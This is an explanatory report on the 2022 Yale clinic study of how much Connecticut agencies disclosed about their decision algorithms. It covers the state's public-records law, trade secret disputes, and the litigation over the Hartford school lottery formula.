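# The 2022 Yale Clinic and Connecticut Foundation for Open Government Report on State Algorithms

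## What is the report, and what did it set out to learn?

In January 2022, the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic (MFIA) at Yale Law School, where law students work on access to government information, published a white paper on the algorithms that Connecticut's state agencies use. An algorithm here is any set of computer instructions an agency uses to make or support a decision, whether or not the program learns from data. The students sent requests under the state's public-records law to the Department of Children and Families (DCF), the State Department of Education (CSDE) and the Department of Administrative Services (DAS), but got little back. Their central conclusion, quoted in the Associated Press' *Panel* (2023), was that "existing disclosure requirements are insufficient to allow meaningful public oversight" of algorithms. They also concluded that the agencies do too little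 to check whether their algorithms work.

This account is based on press coverage, official documents, testimony and articles by people close to the subject, not on the white paper's own text. These sources disagree in places, for instance on whether any agency answered in full, so this account names the source of each finding.

### The clinic and the foundation

MFIA is an advocate as well as a place of study. It represents journalists and documentary makers for free. A grant announced in Local News Lab's *Legal Clinic Fund Expands Support for Local Newsrooms with Five New Grants* was meant to pay for a fellow to build up its legal services for reporters, mainly in Connecticut and the rest of New England. The clinic's Algorithmic Accountability Project produced the white paper.

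The Connecticut Foundation for Open Government (CFOG) took up government algorithms before the Yale clinic did. CFOG promotes open government by educating policymakers and the public, according to a national coalition's directory entry, NFOIC's *Connecticut Foundation for Open Government*. By March 2018 it had a policy paper on the subject by Mitchell Pearlman, the founding executive director of the state commission that enforces the records law. Pearlman discussed the paper in a radio interview, Brad & Dan's *Connecticut foundation pushes for more open government* (2018). His summary of the paper, *Government Algorithms and the Public's Right to Know* (2018), uses the state budget as an example. Several Connecticut offices forecast income and spending from the same data, but they build different assumptions into their programs and can disagree about whether the budget balances. The 2018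 budget was several hundred million dollars out of balance within weeks of passing. Pearlman argued that the public needs to be able to check whether the data or the algorithm was wrong, that trade secrets should give way when the public interest is strong enough, and that the state might then owe their owners some compensation.

Pearlman argued from principle. The clinic's contribution four years later was to go and ask.

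It is less clear whether CFOG also helped produce the 2022 study, which is sometimes called a joint work of the two organizations. CFOG's November 2022 announcement of an award to the clinic, published by CT by the Numbers as *CT Foundation for Open Government Announces Recipients of First Pearlman FOI Award*, credits the findings to the clinic's project and claims no share in them. The news reports name only Yale. CFOG certainly did earlier work on the subject and admired the study, but this evidence doesn't establish that it was a co-author.

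The people involved also belong to a small circle, so their agreement that the study matters counts for less than agreement among strangers would. CFOG's president, William Fish, co-wrote a standard guide to the state's records law. Colleen Murphy, who runs the commission that enforces that law, sat on the committee that chose the award winners.

### How Connecticut's records law works

Connecticut's Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which is separate from the federal law of the same name, passed the legislature unanimously in 1975. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Freedom of Information Act* (2026), every record that a public agency keeps on file is public unless a federal law or state statute provides otherwise. An agency therefore needs an exemption to withhold a record. The exemption that matters most for algorithms covers trade secrets.

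Anyone in Connecticut may request public records without giving a reason. The state's Supreme Court has held that the requester's status and motive are irrelevant (Fish and Millinger, 2022, *Open Government Guide*). A Yale clinic therefore has no better claim to a document than a parent whose child lost a school lottery. The clinic's experience is a fair guide to other people's legal rights, though they may differ in patience or skill in drafting requests.

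A public record is any recorded information about public business, including computer files, that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, received or retained" or has a right to copy by law or contract. In a 2002 case brought by the *Hartford Courant*, the Connecticut Supreme Court held that an agency may have to write new software, or hire someone to write it, to separate the public part of a database from the exempt part, provided the requester pays.

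But FOIA gives people access to records, which may not answer their questions. Fish and Millinger cite a 1998 Superior Court decision that agencies need not do research for a requester. So if nobody at an agency ever tested a program or wrote down why the agency bought it, the agency may have nothing to send, even if it fully obeys the law. In 2000 the state's Appellate Court held that a private company testing car emissions under a state contract was not itself a public agency, so someone who wants a vendor's records will usually have to go through the agency that hired the vendor. What that agency can hand over depends partly on what its contract entitles it to have.

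A person whose request fails can complain to the Freedom of Information Commission (FOI Commission), which reviews alleged violations and issues orders. Complainants often appear without a lawyer. The Commission can also go to court, according to NEFAC's *Connecticut Public Records Law FAQs* (2024), and an agency can appeal to a judge if the Commission rules against it.

This remedy can be very slow, though on paper it is simple and cheap. In April 2021 Alicia Solow-Niederman asked CSDE for records on the software behind its school lotteries, according to the Connecticut news outlet Inside Investigator. The department withheld some of them. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission decided the complaint on June 7, 2023, more than two years after the request, and then suspended its own order so that the department could appeal, according to its minutes (2023). Paula Sobral Pearlman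 (2023), a Commission attorney, writes in *Public Access and Accountability Legislation* that the Commission had been losing staff since 2011 and had a backlog that the pandemic made worse. An agency also risked little by turning down a request in 2021, because the Commission could fine it at most $1,000 until the legislature raised the limit to $5,000 in 2023.

### Three requests and four measures

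According to Inside Investigator, the clinic picked algorithms that the three departments were already known to use and filed a request about them with each department. It asked DCF about a program for identifying children at risk, CSDE about the program that assigns students to schools, and DAS about software for hiring state employees and contractors. DCF has said that its request came in 2021, so about a year at most passed between the request and the report's publication.

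The requests covered what each algorithm did, how the agency had acquired it and how it had been tested. The clinic then used the answers to assess how much of this information a member of the public could get under current disclosure law. These appear to be the "four metrics" on which the white paper graded the agencies. David DesRoches, a Quinnipiac University professor who wrote about the study the month it came out, gave a slightly different list: which algorithms the agencies use, what they cost, whether they are effective and whether anybody reviews them. His list roughly matches the clinic's, since cost is part of acquisition and review is part of testing.

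The question of what an algorithm does comes first because people cannot contest a decision if they don't know that a program had a part in it. In CT Mirror, Sruthi Venkatachalam, a student in the clinic, gave the example of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas resident with cerebral palsy who had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. At a reassessment in 2016, the state cut this to 32 hours. Dobbs's condition had not changed, but Arkansas had started using an algorithm to allocate care. A description of the program's inputs would also help outsiders look for proxies, which are data that track race or poverty without naming either. *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms* (2023), by the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, described a tenant-screening product that ignored race but counted arrests, including those that never led to a conviction, and so disproportionately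 turned away Black and Hispanic applicants.

Acquisition sounds like a matter for accountants, but the purchase is when an agency has the most power over a vendor. It can insist on evidence that the product works and on the right to see and share the documentation. Because FOIA reaches records that an agency has a contractual right to copy, a badly drafted contract can put information out of the public's reach for years. A purchase can also simply be a bad one. DesRoches recounts that Chicago's child-protection service dropped a predictive tool from Eckerd Connects and Mindshare Technology after it flagged some 4,100 children as almost certain to be killed or injured, while missing children who did die. Connecticut had signed a no-bid contract with the same companies in 2016 and kept it until the end of 2019. (The Advisory Committee repeats the 4,100 figure, but its source is testimony from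 DesRoches, so it is no independent check.)

Testing matters because a program's faults often do not show in its design. Venkatachalam told the Connecticut Advisory Committee about a hiring program at Amazon that learned from ten years of data on the company's workforce. Few of those employees were women, and the program began screening women out, though nobody had instructed it to. Catching this kind of fault requires comparing what the program recommends for different groups. Without a record of that comparison, an outsider cannot tell whether a program is biased.

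### What happened in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment system shows how much damage an unchecked program can do. In October 2013 the state switched to the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and accusations of fraud shot up. The public broadcaster Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials said the system saved money and rooted out fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a nonprofit for workers with unemployment problems, told the broadcaster that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

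Most of the accusations seem to have been wrong. According to the blog Boing Boing (2016), the agency's own review found that 93 percent of those it covered were false, which came to more than 20,000 over two years. Another 30,000 from the same period, out of a little over 50,000 in total, had not yet been reviewed, so the 93 percent does not cover them.

Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8 percent of the fraud findings survived appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported this as a "92% error rate". But the figure covers only people who appealed, and people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that many of the accused never got proper notice, so plenty of people with a good case may have missed their chance. The agency's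 review is therefore better evidence of how often the system was wrong, though the appeals figure is more useful for showing that the state had a warning sign in its own files.

The clinic's questions fit this case closely. A record of what MiDAS did would have shown how far it decided fraud cases without a person involved, and continually comparing its accusations with the results of appeals would have exposed the problem early. But the numbers did not come out until 2016, after the accusations had been sent. In December 2023 the state was still promising to replace what it called an antiquated system, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

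### The limits of the design

Three agencies are a very small sample, and there is evidence that agencies respond very differently to the same request. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request to 248 state agencies across all 50 states. The strictness of a state's law only partly explained how much the agencies released. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about the law from how three agencies behaved. A poor response from DAS could mean that the statute is weak or that DAS handles requests badly, and one request per agency is not enough to tell which.

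The choice of algorithms also limits the study. The clinic asked about programs that had already come to public notice, so its results don't show how many others there are. It is also unclear how this selection affected the results, since officials may find it easier to talk about a program that has been in the news, or may have become more guarded about it. The phrase "known to use" fit DCF's program only loosely, because the department told the Associated Press that it had stopped using the program in 2019, two years before the clinic asked. DCF still had to account for its records, but a retired program is a weaker test of how an agency supervises the software it uses now.

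The study mainly tested how much state agencies would disclose about their algorithms. The students did not run the programs or compare outcomes for different groups, so they could not have determined whether any Connecticut algorithm was biased or fair. Some later summaries are unclear about this. Jess Zaccagnino (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony Supporting Senate Bill 1103*, for the ACLU of Connecticut, that the study "found that these algorithms will make mistakes" and that they magnify biases in historical data. Both points are reasonable as general warnings about algorithms, and the white paper may well have made them, but three records requests could not show that either was true of the programs at DCF, CSDE or DAS.

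The conclusion that agencies test too little also needs some care, because it is inferred from missing records. The inference is fairly good when an agency answers a question about testing and has nothing to show. It is weaker when an agency withholds its files, as DAS did, because those files may include records of tests.

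## What did the three agencies disclose?

According to a February 2023 Associated Press story carried by Fox News, DCF disclosed the most to the clinic, CSDE provided part of what the clinic wanted, and DAS released nothing. Other accounts differ on whether DCF's answer was complete and on how DAS refused.

### DCF's program for finding children at risk

DCF used a program called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, made by the Florida nonprofit Eckerd Kids (later Eckerd Connects) and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. According to Eckerd Kids, the program searched the department's own data for the children at greatest risk of death or another poor outcome, so that staff could give their families extra help. In testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee, Lindert (2016) described how the program worked in Florida, where it began. The software selected cases, and reviewers compared the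 handling of each one with practices linked to better safety, coached caseworkers where they found gaps, and tracked whether the agreed steps happened.

Connecticut probably paid little at first. Eckerd announced that it would donate its services for a year and that another nonprofit, Casey Family Programs, would pay for the second year. DesRoches gives no price for the no-bid contract of 2016 to 2019 and does not say why it ended.

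The clinic received basic information about the program but not its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. DCF said that it did not have the code and that the code was a trade secret. Both statements can be true if the vendor kept the code to itself. The first is more revealing because it means DCF relied on a program its own staff could not inspect.

In September 2016, before the clinic made its request, Morisy (2016), in *Connecticut Department of Children and Families Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, asked DCF for the code, the contracts and any validation studies, which test whether the program predicts what it is supposed to predict. The request went through MuckRock, a website that publishes such correspondence. DCF sent six documents and said it was still reviewing others. The six were a form, a flow chart, a brochure, a fact sheet, a presentation and a "logic model", which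 sets out how a program is meant to achieve its results. The published correspondence shows no reply to two follow-up messages asking about contracts.

A second request that year, *Connecticut Department of Children and Families* (Brauneis, 2016), sought the department's correspondence with its vendors. It pointed out that the logic model mentioned a Mindshare database, developed with support from DCF's technology staff. DCF acknowledged the request, but MuckRock shows no files from it. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who wrote one of the follow-ups to Morisy's request, later published *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, a law-review study of how much the public can learn about government algorithms. So when the Yale students wrote to DCF in 2021, it had known for years that outsiders wanted the contract and any evidence that the program worked.

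### The same program in Illinois

Illinois's Department of Children and Family Services also bought Rapid Safety Feedback, and gave it up two years before Connecticut did. DesRoches and the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights mistakenly place the episode in Chicago, perhaps because the *Chicago Tribune* broke the story. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) reprints long passages from the *Tribune*'s report, which drew on internal data that the paper had obtained under Illinois's public-records law.

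The program gave each child named in an abuse allegation to the state's hotline a score from 1 to 100. The department had told the public that the scores rated a child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. More than 4,100 children scored 90 or above, and 369 of them, all under nine years old, scored 100. If taken literally, the scores meant that about 3,700 of these children would die or be severely injured within two years, which is hard to believe. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

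Eckerd Connects replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases of death and severe harm, and were never probabilities. It conceded that the wording on the Illinois department's portal was confusing and said it had corrected it. It added that the 4,100 were under 3 percent of more than 150,000 cases over two years, and that trained reviewers, not front-line caseworkers, should have been using the information.

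This is a reasonable defense of the number of alerts, since a list of the riskiest 3 percent of cases could be useful if someone has time to review it. But the list needs to include the children who come to serious harm, and it missed some of them. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old in Joliet Township, did not get a high score despite at least ten abuse investigations, and died in April 2017. Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017) adds the case of Itachi Boyle, a 22-month-old who died in Rock Island a month later after eight investigations. Beverly Walker, the department's director, ended the contract because the program "didn't seem to be predicting much."

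A few terrible cases are not enough to calculate a miss rate, though. Measuring accuracy requires knowing how many of the harmed children had received low scores and how many of the 4,100 were later harmed. The *Tribune* passages and Eckerd's reply give neither figure.

Bad data explains at least part of the failure. According to the Associated Press (2017), the *Tribune* found data-entry errors throughout the system's records in two of the death cases, and the program did not link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or other adults in the home. The department was also considering a change in the law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. Eckerd argued that better data would have produced different results. If so, Connecticut's version might have performed better or worse than Illinois's, and only a test on Connecticut's own cases could have shown which.

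Connecticut also had reason to be careful with the evidence from Florida. Lindert testified that no child in the population Eckerd served in Hillsborough County had died of maltreatment in the three years after the program began. But according to Sunshine State News, the *Tribune* found at least five children who died under Eckerd's supervision there in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd answered that four of the deaths were natural or came from unsafe sleep, and that the program had never assessed the fifth child, whose death was an alleged homicide. These claims may be compatible, depending on the dates and on what counts as maltreatment. Such deaths are also rare enough that three years without one in a single county would prove little. Lindert said Eckerd was working on an independent evaluation with Casey Family Programs, which had also agreed to pay for Connecticut's second year.

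Illinois kept one part of the arrangement, Eckerd's training in case analysis, which Walker said was useful. Fifteen staff members and three supervisors were using it to review about 2,700 families' cases. In December 2017, Eckerd still listed Connecticut among the program's users.

### CSDE's school lottery

CSDE runs a lottery for places in magnet schools, technical schools and suburban districts around Hartford. The lottery grew out of *Sheff v. O'Neill*, a 1996 Connecticut Supreme Court ruling that required the state to address segregation in Hartford's schools. About 20,000 children a year apply for 4,000 to 5,000 places.

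The clinic found that the Connecticut State Department of Education (CSDE) had spent more than $650,000 to acquire the "Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance algorithm", according to CT News Junkie. The money probably paid for the software around the algorithm, since the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1962 and anyone may use it for free. In its 2020 request for bids, *School Choice Application and Student Assignment System*, the department asked for a website where families could apply, accounts for school staff, waitlists, training and a help desk. A digital-services company called Blenderbox turns the department's placement rules into code, according to Inside Investigator.

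Deferred acceptance needs two kinds of input. Each student ranks schools, and each school has a priority order of students. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. The school compares the newcomers with the students it is already holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others.
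3. This repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. Only then do the provisional places become final, which is why the method is called "deferred" acceptance.

Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each, and students A, B and C all prefer X to Y. Both schools rank the students in the order A, B, C. All three apply to X, which holds A and rejects B and C. B and C then apply to Y, which holds B and rejects C, leaving C without a seat. If only the priority order changes, to C, A, B, then X holds C, and A and B apply to Y, which holds A.

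| Priority order at both schools | Seat at X | Seat at Y | No seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | C |
| C, A, B | C | A | B |

The students' wishes and the procedure are the same in both rows, but C goes from having no seat to having the best one. Admission depends on the priorities, so someone who knows only that Connecticut uses deferred acceptance knows very little about who gets in.

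Under this method, families who can rank as many schools as they like gain nothing by pretending to prefer a less popular one. If B had listed Y first in the second example, Y would have held B at first but dropped B for A as soon as X rejected A, so applying to Y early would have given B no advantage.

The lottery's director, named Peterson, described the priorities in an older version of the lottery at a hearing transcribed in the Connecticut Superior Court's *Milo Sheff, et al v. William A. O'Neill, et al* (2017). Schools could favor siblings, the children of staff, students living nearby and students coming from certain other schools. For suburban applicants, the computer also ranked towns. One method put towns with the lowest participation in magnet schools first. A newer method favored towns where more of the applicants were neither Black nor Latino, because at least a quarter of each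 magnet school's students were supposed to come from that group. Neither method used an individual applicant's race, and the order of students within a town was random.

Peterson illustrated the difference with a school admitting 20 students. The school might get 13 students from the group it needed under the newer method and eight under the older one. The organizations running the schools could choose between the methods, and one organization refused to use the newer method. Children applying to different magnet schools in the same region therefore competed under different rules.

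That lottery may not have used deferred acceptance. Peterson said that first choices always came before second choices, whereas under deferred acceptance a student's priority does not normally depend on where they ranked the school. The method may have come with the software that CSDE bought in 2020. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that a new settlement has since added income goals to the lottery, with at least 30 percent of incoming magnet students to come from high-income families and no more than 60 percent from low-income ones.

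CSDE gave the clinic only partial information. CT News Junkie reported that the agency refused requests, including some from news outlets, for the source code or an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A dispute over the lottery records later went to court. Much about the lottery was already public, however. In answers to questions from potential vendors, the State of Connecticut listed siblings, ties to staff, town, neighborhood and distance from the school among the factors, and said that the rules varied by operator, program and school. Parents do not have the weights given to these factors, so they cannot work out whether a child with a sibling at the school but a long bus ride ranks above a child who lives next door, or check that the computer ranked them correctly.

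### DAS's hiring software

Much less is known about the DAS program. The department used it in hiring state employees and contractors. David McGuire, who chaired the Advisory Committee, told CT News Junkie that it related to how the department chooses which job applicants "to move forward". The accounts of the clinic's request do not make clear whether the program did something like check that applicants held a required license or score them by their resemblance to past employees, which carries much more risk of bias. They also don't include the supplier or the price.

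Venkatachalam wrote in CT Mirror that DAS kept the clinic waiting for months, then refused the request, citing the algorithm creator's trade secret protections. The students had asked how DAS bought, assessed and used the program. By refusing the entire request, DAS withheld the price and any test results as well as the vendor's formula.

### Where the accounts conflict

The Associated Press, citing the law school, described DCF's response as the only complete one, but Inside Investigator reported that none of the three agencies gave the clinic a complete response. The two outlets probably mean different things by "complete". DCF may have addressed every part of the request without providing the source code.

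The conflicting accounts of DAS's response are harder to reconcile. Inside Investigator reported in the same sentence that the clinic received no response from DAS and that DAS invoked the trade secret exemption to withhold most of the documents. It also reported that all three agencies called their algorithms proprietary. An agency that cites an exemption has responded, so "no response" may mean that DAS sent no records. This would fit the Associated Press report that DAS "provided no information". Venkatachalam's account of a long silence followed by a refusal is probably the most reliable, because Venkatachalam belonged to the clinic and wrote within months of the study.

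### Did the agencies understand and test their programs?

According to Fox News, the white paper also found that the agencies generally knew too little about the trouble their algorithms could cause and were "unconcerned" that so little was public. In a passage quoted by Inside Investigator, the paper said the agencies lacked information about how the algorithms worked, how they had been procured and whether anyone had assessed them for effectiveness or bias.

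An agency may hand over no test report because it never ran a test, because the vendor kept the results, or because staff threw them out or failed to find them. The white paper's conclusion is therefore better supported for some agencies than for others.

The report's criticism is most convincing for DCF. Morisy asked for validation studies in 2016 and the clinic asked about testing in 2021, but neither request has turned up a study. Even without the source code, DCF could have compared the program's scores with what later happened to the children. Still, the six documents from 2016 suggest that DCF staff understood how the program fitted into their casework, even if they could not see how it calculated a score.

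The conclusion looks too broad for CSDE, which seems to have known a good deal more about its lottery than it told the clinic. Peterson testified that the lottery office ran many simulations every year, compared different sorting methods and checked that siblings were placed correctly. In 2020 the department required software that would let its own staff set the priorities and weights, run simulations before each lottery and keep a record of every change to a placement. This evidence is limited, because Peterson was describing the older system and a list of requirements does not prove that staff used the features. The simulations Peterson described were also mostly about meeting integration targets, so they would not necessarily show, for example, whether the lottery put families who move often at a disadvantage.

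DAS withheld its files, so its refusal supports no conclusion about testing either way.

The Advisory Committee later wrote that many government employees do not know whether they are using AI. It relied on testimony from DesRoches, who had already written about the white paper, so this adds little independent support. The committee also cites more useful testimony from Colleen Murphy, the FOI Commission's executive director, that some agencies say they have no relevant records because private companies run their algorithms. This matches DCF's answer about the source code and suggests that other agencies have the same problem.

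The word "unconcerned" is harder to justify from records requests. An official who invokes a trade secret may not care about openness, or may worry about breaking a contract with the vendor. The refusal letter would look much the same either way.

The agencies disclosed little in their first replies to the press. When the Associated Press asked about the study and the Advisory Committee's recommendations in February 2023, DCF said it was reviewing them and DAS said it was working on a response. CSDE officials did not immediately return a message, and a spokesperson for the state's attorney general declined to comment. None disputed the findings, but quick answers to a reporter are weak evidence that the agencies accepted them.

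## Can agencies lawfully keep their algorithms secret?

Connecticut agencies can lawfully keep some algorithms secret, depending on the reason they give. An agency might argue that the records law doesn't mention algorithms, that a vendor has the records, or that the records are trade secrets. In the dispute over the Hartford school lottery, the state eventually won on a fourth argument that had little to do with software.

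### Are algorithms public records?

FOIA has no separate rule for algorithms, and in April 2023 David McGuire and others asked legislators to make the law more explicit, according to CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023). But the existing definition of a public record, which the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission quoted in a 2026 decision, already covers source code on an agency's server and a memo on how much weight to give siblings in a school lottery.

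The trade secret exemption also suggests that algorithms are public records, because it lists "programs" and "formulas" among the things an agency may withhold. Legislators would have had little need to exempt programs if they were not public records. None of the three agencies seems to have relied on the fact that the law does not mention algorithms.

### When the vendor has the records

DCF's statement that it did not have the source code for its child-risk program is a more serious obstacle. FOIA covers records that an agency "used", so a requester could argue that DCF used the code every time it ran the program, but a judge might well answer that DCF used only the scores.

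A separate section of FOIA covers contractors' records, but only for large contracts. *The FOIA, Charter Schools and "Charter Management Organizations"*, by the law firm Pullman & Comley, describes three disputes over companies that manage charter schools. The section did not apply in any of them because the contracts were worth less than $2.5 million. CSDE spent about $650,000 on its lottery system, which is also far below that threshold. For most software, then, public access depends on what the agency wrote into its contract.

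An agency can at least warn vendors early that everything they submit will be a public record. The Connecticut State Department of Education did this when it was looking for lottery software (*Online School Choice Application and Lottery System Software*, 2019). Its notice covered only replies to a preliminary request for information, but nothing obvious prevents an agency from setting similar terms when it buys software.

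An agency also can't justify withholding what it wrote itself by saying that a vendor holds the code. CSDE gives its placement rules to Blenderbox, which turns them into code, so the department must have the rules in some form. It withheld them by calling them a trade secret.

### The trade secret test

Section 1-210(b)(5) of Connecticut's statutes sets two conditions for a trade secret. The information must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

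The information has to meet both conditions. Inside Investigator's summary of the law joins them with "or", but the text of the law quoted in the Connecticut Superior Court's decision in *University of Connecticut v. Freedom of Information Commission et al.* uses "and". Under "or", an agency could turn any file into a trade secret by locking it away.

An agency that claims its records are exempt from disclosure has to prove it. In December 2001 Stephen Whitaker asked the town of Greenwich for its computerized mapping data, and the town refused, citing trade secrets and the security of its computer systems, according to Quimbee's *Director, Department of Information Technology v. Freedom of Information Commission*. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that Greenwich had not shown that the data were a trade secret.

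The same part of the statute protects commercial or financial information that someone gives an agency in confidence. This could help a vendor whose documents fail the trade secret test. It is much less useful to an agency that wants to withhold rules it wrote itself, since nobody gave the agency those rules.

Disclosure could harm vendors. A company may spend years developing a scoring formula that it sells to many governments. If DAS had to give that formula to Yale students under FOIA, it would also have to give it to the vendor's competitors, because the same disclosure rules apply to every requester.

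A New York case shows how much a vendor may want to keep secret. *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision*, in the New York Supreme Court, concerned a program that assesses prisoners' risks and needs. The vendor, equivant, asked to join the case to defend its trade secrets. Its lead statistician said these included the formulas, the scales and the "norming data", the figures on a reference group with which the program compares each person. A rival could use those figures, but an outsider would also need them to check whether the reference group resembles the people being scored, so the vendor's interest conflicts with the public's.

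Connecticut agencies have applied the exemption to "supporting documentation" as well as formulas, claiming that its release would also violate a developer's rights, according to Inside Investigator's *Government's use of algorithms subject of new report, pending legislation*. Some documentation would reveal the formula, but a training manual or an agency's own memo about a purchase may have no value to a competitor. DAS's refusal of the clinic's entire request is therefore hard to defend unless every document it held met both conditions or fell under another exemption.

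### Can the state own a trade secret?

Agencies usually invoke the trade secret exemption to protect private companies. A dispute about sports fans and theatergoers settled whether a public body could have trade secrets of its own.

In 2008 Jonathan Pelto, a former state representative, asked the University of Connecticut for lists of its supporters to start an independent booster group. The university withheld databases of season-ticket buyers, customers of its Jorgensen auditorium, people who had inquired about continuing education, and donors to its libraries. The FOI Commission accepted that some of the lists were valuable, finding, for example, that the Foxwoods and Mohegan Sun casinos could profit from the Jorgensen list. But it reasoned that public agencies "are engaged in governance, not trade", and ordered the university to release the lists, except for donors who had asked to stay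 anonymous.

The Superior Court reversed this in 2010, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in February 2012. *UConn Is Dancin' for a Third Reason* (2012), a post on the law blog Trading Secrets, reports the justices' reasoning that the trade secret exemption does not distinguish between public and private owners. A public agency can therefore create a trade secret and keep it secret, as long as the information meets the statutory conditions.

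Pelto was right that the Connecticut high court's trade secrets ruling helps agencies. A requester can no longer defeat a claim to a state-built algorithm just by pointing out that the state isn't a business. But the agency must still prove economic value and reasonable secrecy. Pelto overstated the ruling by warning, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Conn. high court rules university can withhold trade secrets*, that an agency now only had to label a customer list a trade secret to withhold it.

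In a later case that is closer to algorithms, a state department's consultants used a market simulation model to compare bids. They produced an "answer key" that combined the bidders' data, some of it confidential. The department called the key a trade secret, and both the FOI Commission and the trial court upheld its refusal to release it, according to the Connecticut Appellate Court (2021). So agencies can keep the results of a government model secret, as well as its formula, at least when the results contain other companies' confidential information. The case for trade secrecy is much weaker for the school lottery, which uses families' applications and the state's own rules.

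### The lottery case before the Commission

Four years before the Yale study, CT Mirror (2018) reported that the state did not give families its lottery formula and made no effort to show them results from earlier years.

In April 2021, Alicia Solow-Niederman asked CSDE which data the lottery used and how the department weighted them. She also requested source code, documents validating the procedures, training materials, and correspondence about the benefits and risks of using lotteries. CSDE withheld records, calling them trade secrets. The complaint to the FOI Commission has a 2022 docket number, so it came at least eight months after the request.

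The request was probably part of the clinic's study or closely connected to it. Both concerned CSDE's lottery, and the dates fit. Immediately after describing the study's lottery findings, CT News Junkie discusses the refused requests and a case about them then pending before the Commission. The minutes list Solow-Niederman's lawyer as "David A. Shulz", apparently a misspelling of David A. Schulz, a director of the clinic. But Inside Investigator's report on the case does not mention the clinic, so the connection isn't certain.

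The Commission rejected the trade secret claim. It voted 5–0 to adopt the hearing officer's report (Mayo, 2023, *Minutes of the Commission's special meeting of June 7, 2023*).

CSDE had tightly restricted access to the algorithm, so it had a good argument that it had made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It lost because the Commission found that the department gained no independent economic value from keeping the algorithm confidential, and that students would gain none from learning the weights. This is compatible with the University of Connecticut ruling, because the university competed with other venues for ticket buyers, whereas nobody competes with the state to run Hartford's school lottery.

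The trade secret exemption protects information with commercial value. Preventing cheating is a different aim and would need a different exemption. The department may have good reason to worry about cheating, because a place at a good school is worth a lot to a family, and a family who knew the weights might move house or give a false address to improve its chances.

The Commission's reasoning would apply to many rules agencies write for work only the government does, such as a formula for allocating home care or choosing which restaurants to inspect. It would apply less well to commercial products. Eckerd's child-risk program was in use in several states, and whoever made DAS's hiring software probably has competitors too. Those companies could plausibly show that secrecy is worth money to them, but they would have to show it for each kind of record.

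### The court's different answer

CSDE appealed, and in the first three months of 2025 the Superior Court in New Britain ruled that the agency could withhold the records. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *2025 Court Decisions* (2025) lists the ruling among that year's decisions, and Ground News' *Court rules school lottery algorithm exempt from FOIA* (2025) dates the first news report to April 1, almost four years after the request. The Commission's list shows no appellate ruling in the case in 2025, though someone may have filed an appeal. Inside Investigator reported in a later story on the lottery that the algorithm was still secret.

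The court relied on an exemption for records about "strategy and negotiations" in pending litigation involving a public agency, rather than on trade secrecy. The exemption lasts until the litigation is over. In this case, the litigation was *Sheff v. O'Neill*, the desegregation case that gave rise to the lottery.

Families of 18 children from the Hartford area filed *Sheff* in April 1989 and asked the court to keep control of the case until they had full relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sheff v. O'Neill*. The state's Supreme Court ruled for them in 1996, finding that drawing school districts along town lines had been a key cause of segregation, but it did not specify a remedy. The two sides returned to court repeatedly, and the Center for Children's Advocacy's *Sheff v. O'Neill* lists five agreements between 2013 and 2020.

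In January 2022 the state announced a settlement that would end more than 30 years of "litigation and court oversight", according to *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Seek Legislative Authorization* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2022). The parties asked for a permanent injunction that March. Three years later, the Superior Court held that the case was still pending.

The court reasoned that the injunction gives the plaintiffs ten years to go back to court if they think the state is breaking its "material terms". A judge could then change the remedy. The central legal question, how to end segregation in Hartford's schools, was therefore not finally settled, so the exemption still applied.

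This is a reasonable argument that *Sheff* is pending, despite what the governor's office said in 2022. It is less clear why the formula for assigning seats counts as strategy or negotiation. The passages Inside Investigator quotes from the ruling are mostly about whether the case is over.

The state's best answer is probably that it uses the formula to comply with the injunction. The settlement requires CSDE to analyze placements every year and check whether they meet socioeconomic goals, so the plaintiffs could learn from the weights where the state might fall short and how much room it has to bargain. But CSDE needs some rule for assigning seats every spring, whether or not anyone is suing it, and it applies that rule to thousands of families. Such a rule is very different from a lawyer's memo about settlement terms. The disputed passages in *Energy Policy Advocates v. Freedom of Information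 Commission*, a 2023 Connecticut Superior Court case, by comparison, came from documents of the attorney general's office.

The state's Supreme Court has also limited the reach of very similar wording in the rules for closed meetings. In 2015 it held that Monroe's zoning commission should not have met in private to discuss a matter that was not before any court, according to the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *Court Decisions 2015* (2015). That precedent would stop an agency from invoking a lawsuit that nobody has brought. It helps less with *Sheff*, where a case exists and the dispute is over which records belong to it.

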